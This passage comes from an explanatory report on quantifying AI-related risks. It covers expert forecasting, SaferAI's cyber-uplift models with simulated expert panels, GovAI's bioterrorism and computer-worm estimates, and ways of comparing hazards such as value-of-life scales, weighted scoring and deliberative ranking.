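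*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends another method, reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to understand opposing arguments, and they can be scored immediately. In the tournament, the forecasters who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates for every danger. But people who are good at predicting others' answers may not be good at predicting events, and if a whole panel shares an error, the method rewards people for predicting that error.

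More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, when the Delphi study's five-year horizon ends. Five years without an AI catastrophe would count against the 85% figure, which implies only a 15% chance of that outcome. The same outcome would be unsurprising under the correlated version of the estimates, which implies a 75% chance of it.

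## How do quantitative models estimate the risk AI adds?

Quantitative models separate the dozens of judgements that an expert would otherwise combine in their head when estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Analysts ask how many criminal groups carry out a type of attack, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs, then calculate the total with and without AI. Experts still supply most of the numbers, but readers can see each one and replace it.

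### A method from reactors and aircraft

Engineers call this approach probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of failures that could cause an accident, give each step a probability, and calculate how often to expect the accident. Regulators can then set a numerical limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US aviation regulator, which requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

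The US nuclear regulator published the first large study of this kind in 1975. The study suggested that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. Critics attacked its estimates, and in early 1979 the regulator withdrew some of its support. A few months later, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began with a minor fault that operators' mistakes made worse. People who build risk models for AI often cite this history because it suggests that poor estimates can still show which risks need attention.

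The comparison is limited because it is hard to list the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, and because nobody has records of AI-assisted attacks comparable to the records reactor engineers keep for pumps and valves.

Murray and colleagues describe an adaptation by Wisakanto and colleagues that starts from an AI model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access. To estimate the chance of a harmful scenario, analysts multiply three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse leads to harm. For example, invented values of 80%, 10% and 5% give a chance of 0.4%. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of precise figures. Murray and colleagues consider the method systematic but warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

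Analysts can estimate costs instead of probabilities. Murray and colleagues cite Rodriguez and colleagues, who used more than 12,000 real incidents to identify the steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. Cost is a natural measure for criminals who want a profit, but it is less suitable for harms such as loss-of-control accidents, which involve no attacker with a budget.

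### An extortion example

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each try to extort 20 companies a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The groups make 1,000 attempts and succeed 50 times, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. Now suppose that AI raises all four factors:

| Factor | Without AI | Uplift | With AI | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
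| Groups | 50 | 1.2 times | 60 | 19% |
| Attempts per group a year | 20 | 1.5 times | 30 | 43% |
| Success rate | 5% | 1.3 times | 6.5% | 28% |
| Loss per success | $2 million | 1.1 times | $2.2 million | 10% |
| Expected loss a year | $100 million | 2.57 times | $257 million | 100% |

AI adds $157 million, which is more than the $110 million found by summing the four percentage increases (20, 50, 30 and 10), because each increase also enlarges the effect of the others.

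The last column divides the credit in proportion to the logarithm of each uplift, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. This is a simple case of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. In the example, the police would have more reason to worry about the number of attempts than the size of the ransoms.

The arithmetic is easy, but the uplifts are much harder to justify because no one keeps statistics on how much AI increases the number of attempts a gang makes.

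### How SaferAI estimates the uplift

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published a six-step method in December 2025 and applied it to cyber attacks.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 possible combinations. They removed those that were unrealistic, historically rare or nearly identical to others, as well as those in which they expected AI to make little difference, leaving nine. Because of that last rule, the nine are not a representative sample of cyber attacks, and the proportion that show uplift is a poor guide to AI's effect on cyber crime in general.

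In the second step, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* splits each scenario into the four factors from the extortion example. It divides the success rate further, into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue, and assumes that an attacker must complete every step. The paper avoids full attack trees because a tree describes one network, such as a particular hospital's, and no single network can represent thousands of different companies. A detailed tree would also require more estimates than experts have time to make.

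Dividing a step into smaller ones makes each easier to think about, but it can leave out some of the ways the step could happen. An expert who estimates whether a hostile state would get into a network can draw on everything they know about how states operate. If the question covers only three methods, the estimate will leave out any other method the state might use.

The third step is to estimate the baseline. The researchers used crime statistics, reports from security companies and past cases, mostly from a period when few attackers used AI. These sources are incomplete because victims often keep attacks secret and criminals don't report their failures. A specialist then reviewed each scenario. To test such reviews, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had altered along with their explanations. He objected to all three. But the test involved only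 one person, and noticing a wrong number is easier than supplying the right one.

Fourth, the researchers needed indicators, measurements of an AI model that give indirect evidence about the factors. They chose benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, because anyone can repeat them cheaply for each new model. Trials with real users are more informative, but expensive, and their results apply only to the models tested. The researchers kept two of more than 20 cyber security benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is based on 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to report them. At the time, leading models could complete 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

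In the fifth step, experts converted benchmark results into uplift. They imagined an AI model that could reliably solve a given task and all easier ones but usually failed at harder ones, then estimated, for example, the probability that a criminal group with full access to that model would complete one step of an attack. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks of increasing difficulty. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a modified two-round Delphi study. The work was so demanding that the experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms.

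### People and language models as experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts. The model also estimated the scenario that a human panel had covered, so that the researchers could compare the two panels.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if a panel's estimates for the number of groups, the attempts per group and the loss per success were all 70% lower, its total would be 37 times smaller. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more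 than ten times as large.

Agreement with the human experts would not prove the language model right, since the experts could be wrong too. But some of its answers are hard to defend regardless of what the experts said. It sometimes estimated a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, even though a hypothetical AI model that could solve the harder task could, by definition, also solve the easier one. The experts also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

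A comparison between scenarios should therefore use the same kind of panel throughout. If an analyst used the human estimates for ransomware and the simulated ones for phishing, ransomware could rank first simply because its estimates came from people.

### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation

The sixth step is to combine the estimates, and a Bayesian network helps when several factors depend on the same thing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI model is good at advanced hacking. If it is, an attacker who uses it has a 60% chance of getting into a company's network and then a 60% chance of spreading through it. If it isn't, each chance is 10%. The attacker's chance of doing both is 36% in the first case and 1% in the second, which averages 18.5%. An analyst who ignored their shared dependence on the model's ability would multiply the average chances, 35% each, and get only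 about 12%.

In the network, arrows run from the AI model's hacking ability to each of the two steps, so the calculation treats the case where the model is good at hacking separately from the case where it isn't. Analysts can also use the network to revise their estimate of that ability if they learn that an attacker has completed both steps, which raises the chance that the model is good at hacking from 50% to 97%.

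SaferAI's networks have a similar structure, with benchmark results feeding into the factors and each step depending on the one before. The researchers kept the networks simple, so they can be used to calculate the total risk but not to answer every question about how the parts are related. The networks also leave out a link between the success rate and the number of attackers, although more criminals would probably try an attack that worked more often.

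Monte Carlo simulation then shows how the experts' uncertainty affects the total. For each factor, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The researchers turned each answer into a probability distribution. In every run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves links between that expert's estimates. For example, someone who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect larger losses.

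Multiplying the best guesses would usually give too low an average. If an attack most likely costs $2 million but could cost anything from $1 million to $9 million, SaferAI's formula for quantities, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, gives an average of $3 million. The average is higher than the best guess because the loss could be up to $7 million above that guess but at most $1 million below it.

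### What the nine models found

The table shows how the expected annual loss in each scenario changed when attackers used the best AI of late 2025. The simulated experts supplied these uplifts.

| Attacker | Attack | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing, then redirecting a company's payments | Largest increase |
| One to three people | Stealing data with bought passwords, then extortion | Increase |
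| One to three people | Phishing for access to sell to other criminals | Increase |
| Group of about ten | Flooding a bank's or company's online services with traffic | Increase |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm | Increase |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware against a large firm | Decrease |
| State-level team | Sabotage of smaller infrastructure | Increase |
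| State-level team | Sabotage of larger infrastructure | Increase |
| One of the most capable states | Espionage | Decrease |

The two decreases are surprising, because a spy agency that finds an AI model unhelpful can stop using it. The simulated experts said that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also gives a technical reason. The simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. In the example above, if the range for the cost of an attack shrank from $1–9 million to $1.5–2.5 million, the average would fall from $3 million to $2 million. This would look like an effect of AI, although the best guess had not changed. The same error could also hide part of the uplift in the other seven scenarios.

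The largest estimated increase, for phishing, has a different weakness. It depends more on the simulated experts' general impression of AI than on test results, because neither benchmark measures how well an AI model deceives people. The experts reasoned that AI can already research victims and write personalised emails, which is plausible.

No factor was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought that attackers who tried more often would face a greater risk of arrest and lack the infrastructure they needed. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The models estimate that total risk would be considerably higher than with late-2025 AI if AI could reliably do all the tasks in both benchmarks.

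The researchers also examined whether AI lets criminals attack bigger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking small firms rose but the number attacking large ones barely did. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew faster for large targets than for small ones, especially with AI more capable than that of late 2025.

SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions but thinks they may help set priorities. Using them to rank the nine scenarios still seems optimistic, because the order may partly reflect how the language model generates its ranges. The results are more useful for showing what a quantitative risk model can produce with better inputs.

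### How uncertainty grows

Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the result more uncertain than any of them. In the extortion example, suppose each of the four factors in the with-AI case is known only to within a factor of 3 either way. For the number of groups, this means a 90% chance that the true figure is between 20 and 180. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve.

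When a model multiplies four factors, each known to within a factor of 3, independent errors partly cancel out. The uncertainty in the logarithm of the total is only twice that of one factor, because the square root of 4 is 2. The total is therefore known to within a factor of 3 squared, or 9. If the middle estimate is $257 million, the 90% range runs from about $29 million to $2.3 billion.

A few very large possible losses also raise the mean to about $630 million, well over twice the median. Two analysts using the same model could therefore report quite different figures if one gave the median and the other the mean.

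If the errors are not independent, the range can be much wider. For example, an expert who overestimates AI's usefulness to criminals may set all four factors too high. In the worst case, the four errors are equally large and always go the same way, so the total could be off by a factor of 81 (3⁴) in either direction, which gives a range from about $3 million to $21 billion.

Splitting an estimate into more factors can make the total more or less precise. With nine independent factors, each known to within a factor of 3, the total would be known only to within a factor of 27. If the split let experts estimate each one to within a factor of 2, the total would be known to within a factor of 8, slightly better than with four factors. SaferAI's approach therefore depends on whether experts answer smaller questions more accurately.

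The relative increase in losses from AI can be easier to estimate than the increase in dollars. If analysts miscount the criminal groups, their loss estimates with and without AI will be off by the same proportion, so the error cancels out when they divide one by the other. But even if they knew that AI multiplied losses by exactly 2.57, knowing the baseline only to within a factor of 9 would mean the loss AI adds could still be anywhere from $17 million to $1.4 billion.

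A range of results can still help a developer or regulator. In the example with independent errors, the expected annual loss has about a 15% chance of exceeding $1 billion. A threshold for expected loss would also require a specific threat model, which existing thresholds for AI-enabled cyber threats usually lack, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley.

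### A biological test and its consequences

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, also converts test results into estimates of harm, but uses fewer factors. Its researchers suppose that a test has produced a specific, worrying result, and estimate how much the risk would rise.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reports that AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. It also reports a significant effect in a separate study of the operational side of an attack. In its model, which draws on past cases, expert elicitation and the frequency of comparable events, the annual chance of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

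GovAI equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage, which implies a value of about $12 million per death. If those are the deaths AI adds, the average epidemic in the model would kill about two million people (10,000 ÷ 0.005). The value per death and the average death toll could each change the conclusion as much as the estimate of AI's effect. For example, if the average epidemic killed 200,000 people, the expected deaths would fall to 1,000 a year, even with the same test result.

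Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median ranges, although everyone's estimates were highly uncertain. The estimate is also conditional, so it doesn't mean that AI now causes 10,000 expected deaths a year. Hong and colleagues' biology trial found no clear benefit for novices, but the upper end of its confidence interval corresponds to a rise of almost 11 percentage points, about as large as the effect GovAI imagined. (The tasks and participants were different, which makes this only a rough comparison.)

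### Computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses the same approach for malware that spreads by itself and destroys or locks data. In its hypothetical test result, AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop "elite exploits" within three months. These are attack tools that work against very widely used software, give the attacker a high degree of control, and spread without anyone clicking on anything.

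The model sorts possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to. It then calculates the chance that at least one class attacks and multiplies that by the damage.

A simplified version with two classes of attacker and invented numbers shows why AI could add so much risk. Suppose states have a 90% chance of being able to launch a worm and a 10% chance of being willing, which makes the chance of a state attack 9%. Individual hackers have a 1% chance of being able and a 95% chance that at least one is willing, which makes the chance of a hacker attack about 1%. The chance of an attack from either class is about 10%, so a worm that would cost $10 billion has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If AI raises the hackers' chance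 of being able to 30%, the expected loss rises to about $3.5 billion, because at least one hacker was already likely to be willing.

GovAI's researchers made their own estimates and also surveyed experts and superforecasters. In the first wave, in mid-2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts responded. In the second, around the end of the year, the same number of superforecasters but only four experts did. They estimated the parts of the model, and in the first wave they also estimated the overall risk directly:

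| Estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | After the imagined test result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, median expert | About 12% | 41% |
| Same, median superforecaster | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Same, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The relative increases are fairly consistent, between 3 and 4.5 times, but the dollar amounts are not. The researchers calculated a baseline of $2.4 billion a year from the experts' probability of a $10 billion worm and a damage range of $10 billion to $100 billion, but the experts directly estimated total damage at $15 billion. For superforecasters, the two figures were about $1 billion and $10 billion. The direct estimates also include smaller worms, but these can't easily explain the gap because the researchers expect the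 largest attacks to do most of the damage.

Past losses support the lower figures. Two worms since 2009 have each caused at least $1 billion in damage, which makes the average loss roughly $1 billion a year. The researchers therefore consider the respondents' direct baseline estimates implausible and rely more on the other methods. Using their own risk model, they estimate that AI increases losses by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. This estimate counts only the first major worm, because a first attack might either prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

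The survey had other weaknesses. Respondents couldn't discuss their answers, some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report, and the researchers chose the damage range themselves. The main risk model also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. Respondents expected less danger if a developer used safeguards or gave defenders a four-month head start than if it let anyone download the AI model, but they disagreed about how much less.

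AI may also reach the imagined result sooner than respondents thought. Their median forecasts ranged from 2029 to 2032. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic previewed a model called Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Anthropic model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic reported these results itself, and they were obtained by expert teams with large computing budgets. Even so, GovAI's researchers find it hard to rule out that a version of such a model without safeguards would meet their condition, and they now call the forecasts conservative.

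### Do the models add anything to expert opinion?

Critics of SaferAI's approach argue that benchmarks are weak evidence about real attacks. Unlike a criminal, someone solving a hacking-competition puzzle knows that a solution exists and faces no security staff watching for intruders. SaferAI's researchers accept that their indicators are imperfect and would like evaluations that resemble real attacks more closely. For now, experts have to use their judgement to estimate what benchmark results imply about real attacks.

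Some critics would therefore skip the small questions, give security experts a full description of a new AI model, and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. The experts could then consider factors that the quantitative model omits, such as changes in criminals' and defenders' behaviour. In the extortion example, AI makes the average attempt 43% more profitable for the criminals, if their income rises in line with victims' losses. If the number of groups grew by another 43% as a result, the annual loss would be $368 million instead of $257 million. If companies instead improved their defences and halved the success rate, the loss would be $129 million. Both effects are plausible, but SaferAI's current models don't include them.

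People who favour detailed models reply that a broad question hides the same difficulties. One expert may assume that companies improve their defences and another that they don't, and nobody can tell from their totals. In GovAI's worm survey, direct questions did not clearly give better answers than the detailed model, since respondents' direct estimates of total damage were about ten times the historical average. This is only one small survey, but it gives a reason to ask both kinds of question and investigate when the answers conflict.

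A related objection is that the inputs are mostly opinion. Running the simulation thousands of times works out precisely what follows from nine people's beliefs, but it adds no data, and those beliefs may share a mistake. The choice of model structure is also a judgement. If experts agree about every small question but disagree about the total risk, a model built by the organisers may only hide that disagreement.

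As with threat modelling, the best argument for these models is that their assumptions are explicit, so people can see where they disagree. A critic who thinks AI will double the number of attempts in the extortion example, rather than multiply it by 1.5, can change that number and see the loss rise from $257 million to $343 million. A claim that the risk is "significant" can't be checked in this way. SaferAI's experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which suggests that better crime statistics would help. But the researchers found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so better data on one of them would not be enough.

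This defence is a better reason to publish the models than to believe their results. Believing them would require evidence that their predictions match what happens, and nobody has shown that yet. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent records show no change, the modellers should review their estimates. But records of cyber crime are incomplete and defences improve over time, so a small difference between prediction and outcome could have many explanations. For bioterrorism, this comparison would take far too long, because even a decade without an attack would be weak evidence.

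The baseline is also becoming harder to check as more attackers use AI. A fairer test would compare different types of attack. SaferAI's models predict that AI increases losses from amateur phishing more than from any of the other eight types. If the researchers published such predictions in advance and insurers supplied consistent claims data, a few years of it could show whether losses grew fastest for the attacks with the highest predicted uplift. Some of the nine types, such as espionage, rarely lead to insurance claims, but the test could begin with phishing and ransomware.

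## Can risks from different domains be put on one scale?

Phishing and ransomware mostly cost their victims money, so an analyst can compare them in dollars. Governments also have to compare cyber attacks with pandemics, earthquakes and nuclear terrorism. These events do different kinds of harm, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### The value of a life in a severity scale

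A pandemic mainly kills people, an oil spill ruins coastline, and an attack on a government network stops officials from working. Lundberg and Willis point out that ranking such hazards by deaths alone underrates cyber attacks, and leaving out environmental damage underrates oil spills.

Designers of severity scales usually deal with this by listing several kinds of harm at each level. This sets an exchange rate between the harms, whether or not the designers intend one. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the thresholds for catastrophe were a million deaths and $100 billion. Treating them as equal implies a value of $100,000 per life. In the Australian expert survey, according to Australians for AI Safety, the top band began at 1,000 deaths a year or A$20 billion in economic damage, which implies A$20 million per life. Even after currency conversion, that is more than 100 times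 the Delphi study's figure.

Governments have official figures for valuing deaths in money. The US Department of Transportation values a "statistical life" at roughly $13 million, and Australian government guidance gives between A$5 million and A$6 million. Economists work out such figures from what people will pay to reduce small risks, so they are not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

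At the American value, a million deaths correspond to $13 trillion, and $100 billion corresponds to only about 7,700 deaths. A financial loss therefore reaches the top level of the Delphi scale much more easily than a loss of life does, which favours risks such as unemployment over risks such as biological attack. The Australian scale leans the other way at the top, and its exchange rate changes from band to band:

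| Band in the Australian survey | Deaths above | Cost above | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 9 | A$20 million | A$2.2 million |
| Severe | 200 | A$2 billion | A$10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1,000 | A$20 billion | A$20 million |

Both research teams offered the thresholds as alternatives so that experts could rate a purely financial disaster and a deadly one on the same form. Neither team intended a trade-off between money and lives, but anyone who uses the ratings to rank a financial risk against a deadly one makes that trade-off.

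Many harms have no official value. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, gives civilisation-wide loss of privacy as one example of catastrophic harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a six-level scale. The lowest level includes both one death and large protests that seriously disrupt the economy. The third level starts at 700 deaths and also includes a regional conflict that grows into limited warfare. People could reasonably disagree with either pairing, and data could not settle the disagreement.

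### Attackers who read the ranking

Terrorists, unlike earthquakes, may move to a weaker target when defences improve, so acting on a ranking can change the risks it describes. Suppose analysts estimate a 4% chance each year of an attack on an airport and a 1% chance of an attack on a railway station. The government ranks airports first and guards them, and the attackers switch to stations. The ranking is now wrong, even if both estimates were right when the analysts made them.

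The quality of the data differs just as much. American records of tornado deaths go back more than 100 years, although the older ones may not reflect today's danger. No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon, so analysts have to combine experts' guesses about likelihood with models of the damage and evidence from the Second World War.

A single number can hide whether deaths were counted or forecast. The University of Queensland (2026) surveyed 933 Australians and found that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which it says kills about 150 people a year. It compared this with expert assessments that put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day. That would be about 600,000 deaths a year. The aviation figure is a count of actual deaths, while the AI figure comes from forecasts, in which a small chance of an enormous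 disaster can account for nearly all the expected deaths. Someone who saw only the two numbers might think that AI already kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

### Double counting and the length of the list

AI causes some harm directly and makes several other listed risks worse, so analysts have to decide where to count its effects. Suppose the expected annual losses are £150 million from cyber attacks, £60 million from biological attacks and £10 million from AI accidents, and that AI adds £50 million of the cyber losses and £20 million of the biological losses.

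| Entry | Uplift counted under AI | Uplift counted under each threat | Uplift counted under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | £100 million | £150 million | £150 million |
| Biological attack | £40 million | £60 million | £60 million |
| AI | £80 million | £10 million | £80 million |
| Total | £220 million | £220 million | £290 million |

Counting the uplift under both headings overstates the total by £70 million. The other two methods give the correct total, but AI ranks second under one and last under the other, so its rank depends partly on the choice of accounting method. Emergency planners would probably want the uplift counted under each threat, and an AI regulator would want it counted under AI.

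The order also depends on how finely analysts divide the risks. According to Lundberg and Willis's best estimates, terrorist bombings, anthrax attacks, nuclear detonations and cyber attacks together kill an average of 230 Americans a year, and earthquakes, hurricanes and tornadoes together kill 180. Most of the 230 are expected deaths from a nuclear detonation that has never happened. The attacks rank first if each group is a single entry, but three of the four kinds of attack rank below tornadoes if all seven hazards are listed separately.

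Lundberg and Willis don't think there is one correct way to divide a list of risks. Analysts can sort them by target, city, industry or hazard, and the choice should suit the purpose and the organisation that will use the list. AI could likewise be one entry or, as in the Delphi study, 24.

### The advice to Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security handles terrorism, natural disasters, border control and more, and in the late 2000s it was trying to measure these risks on a common scale. Congress asked for an independent review from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. In *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), the council's committee told the department not to attempt a single assessment of all its risks.

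The committee rejected integrated analysis, which converts every risk into one common measure, as impractical and likely to mislead. It recommended comparative analysis, which sets the risks side by side, each with its own measures, such as deaths, money and days of disruption.

The committee gave several reasons. Terrorists adapt, so the likelihood of a successful attack changes over time. The social effects of terrorism are hard to analyse, and political reactions to an attack, including overreactions, can matter as much as the attack itself. The department's models also rested on different assumptions, so adding their results could produce errors that nobody would notice. The committee found that none of the department's methods, apart from its natural disaster models, were yet adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid. It thought even comparing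 earthquake and flood risks on one piece of land raised difficult questions.

Large companies do combine their risks into one figure. Banks, for example, calculate economic capital, the money they would need to survive very bad outcomes. The committee argued that the department's risks are much less alike than a bank's, nearly all of which end in a loss of money. The department has no equivalent measure.

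Department officials were more confident. A 2009 working paper had concluded that terrorism could be compared with natural hazards, though it acknowledged that the common scale might be a problem. The paper relied on an informal poll of risk analysts who volunteered, and the committee took their answers as evidence that such comparisons were still a subject of research, not an established method.

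The recommendation applied to the department's abilities "at this time", so better methods could overturn it. The committee was more hopeful about analysing a set of possible measures together, since one measure, such as better disease surveillance, can help against both a biological attack and an influenza pandemic. For AI, its objections still seem strong because misuse involves adversaries who adapt, catastrophic AI accidents have no historical record, and the available estimates come from methods as different as analysing insurance claims and surveying experts.

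### Ten hazards and 17 attributes

Lundberg and Willis then tried the kind of comparison the committee had recommended. They found 41 attributes that earlier work had used to describe disasters, and reduced these to 17, which they applied to their ten hazards. Twelve describe harm, including deaths, injuries, psychological damage, economic loss, environmental damage, people displaced and disruption of government. The other five affect how people see a risk, such as whether humans cause it, whether individuals can avoid it and how well scientists understand it.

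Lundberg and Willis drew their estimates from 137 documents. They averaged historical records where possible, and used models, expert opinion or similar events where there was little history. For a cyber attack on critical infrastructure, for example, they used computer failures on public transport and the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. They rounded each estimate to one digit, recorded the lowest and highest figures in the literature, and asked outside specialists on each hazard to check the results.

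| Hazard | Average deaths a year | Deaths in the worst single event | Economic damage in the worst single event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 4,000 | 300,000–2 million | $70–200 billion |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 200 | 100,000–800,000 | $1–10 trillion |
| Earthquakes | 100 | 5,000–20,000 | $60 billion–1 trillion |
| Hurricanes | 40 | 2,000–4,000 | $60–200 billion |
| Tornadoes | 40 | 300–700 | $0.9–3 billion |
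| Anthrax attack | 20 | 3,000–20,000 | $0.3–100 billion |
| Terrorist bombings | 10 | 200–2,000 | $1–40 billion |
| Industrial chemical accident | 8 | 3,000–20,000 | $2–700 billion |
| Oil spills | 1 | 200 | $4–40 billion |
| Cyber attack on critical infrastructure | 0 | 0–10 | $0.1–10 billion |

The single figures for average deaths look more exact than they are, because the low and high estimates behind them can be very far apart. The ten hazards make 45 pairs, and in 26 of them the ranges for average deaths overlap, so we can't tell which hazard kills more people on average. The ranges overlap in only eight pairs for deaths in the worst event, and in about half of the pairs for the other attributes. Terrorism has the widest ranges, natural disasters the narrowest, and accidents fall between them.

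Economic estimates also depend on which consequences analysts count. Some included the cost of two wars in the damage from the September 11, 2001 attacks. Others thought that a mature economy would soon make up for much of the loss from any disaster.

Lundberg and Willis conclude that the numbers can be used to separate large risks from small ones and to identify what makes each large risk large. Influenza stands out for its effects on health, earthquakes and nuclear detonation for economic damage, and hurricanes for disrupting society. In a few cases one hazard is worse than another in every respect, so ranking the two requires no exchange rate. They give the example of hurricanes, which they say equal or exceed tornadoes on every attribute, although their table gives tornadoes the higher range for people displaced. In most pairs, each hazard is worse in some respects. They therefore agree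 with the National Research Council that the department should not use a single measure and that decision-makers should see the separate attributes.

The research ended in early 2011, so its figures for cyber attack predate today's AI. It used no classified information, which may matter for rare kinds of terrorism, though officials usually try to stop any specific plot they learn of, and this removes it from the remaining risk.

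### Scoring with weights

Faced with 17 attributes, an analyst may want to score each risk on every attribute, give each attribute a weight and add up the results. This is multi-criteria scoring. Take two invented risks, each scored from 0 to 100. Risk A scores 10 on deaths and 80 on economic loss, while risk B scores 60 and 40. If deaths carry a weight of w and economic loss carries the rest, then:

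Score of A = 10w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 70w

Score of B = 60w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 20w

The scores are equal when 40 = 90w, which makes w, the weight on deaths, about 44%. A ranks first at any lower weight (59 to 46 at 30%), and B ranks first at any higher one (50 to 45 at 50%). A reader who sees only the final scores wouldn't know that the choice of weight decided the order.

A weight also sets an exchange rate between deaths and money. Suppose that a score of 100 means 1,000 deaths or a loss of £10 billion. A then means 100 deaths and a loss of £8 billion, and B means 600 deaths and a loss of £4 billion. B kills 500 more people and A costs £4 billion more, so the two are equal if a life is worth £8 million. The 44% weight on deaths expresses the same judgement, but it is much harder to argue about than a value per life.

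Another disadvantage of percentage weights is that their meaning depends on which other risks are on the list. Suppose deaths have a weight of 40%, so A leads B by 52 to 48. The analyst then adds a severe AI scenario that would cost £20 billion, and stretches the economic scale so that 100 means £20 billion. The economic scores of A and B fall by half, to 40 and 20. B now leads by 36 to 28, although neither risk has changed. By keeping the weight at 40%, the analyst doubled the implied value of a life from £6.7 million to £13.3 million. Stating the value of a life directly would have prevented this.

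Real scoring systems have had similar faults. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helped distribute grants with a formula that weighted threat at 20% and consequences at 80%. The formula assumed that every place was equally vulnerable, and population dominated the score for consequences, so the National Research Council observed that it came close to a simple count of people. In another of the department's systems, a high metal fence with barbed wire scored 71 for protection and a six-foot wooden fence scored 13. Nobody at the department could tell the Council's committee whether the ratio of those numbers meant anything, but presenters went on to show graphs based on such scores.

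Weighted scores are still useful if analysts publish the scores for each attribute and show which weights change the ranking. If risk A ranked first at every weight between 20% and 80%, most people could accept the ranking without agreeing on the value of a life.

### Letting informed people decide

Deliberative risk ranking, which leaves the weighing to informed groups, has five steps:

1. Choose the risks.
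2. Choose the attributes that describe them.
3. Write a summary of each risk, with the same attributes in the same format.
4. Choose participants and have them rank the risks.
5. Analyse the rankings, including where people disagree and why.

Lundberg and Willis prepared their ten hazards for such an exercise, and RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* describes it. Three groups met in late 2012, one of eight people in Pittsburgh and two of nine in the Los Angeles area. The organisers recruited the 26 participants online and through school parent–teacher associations. The groups were varied in age, race and education but weren't a representative sample of Americans.

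Each session lasted five to six hours. Participants first read the summaries and ranked the hazards alone. They then ranked the attributes by importance, and the organisers calculated the order of hazards that those priorities implied. Someone who cared most about deaths but had ranked influenza near the bottom would see the conflict in the calculated order. Participants revised their rankings, discussed the hazards and agreed on a group ranking. Finally, each person ranked the hazards again and was free to disagree with the group.

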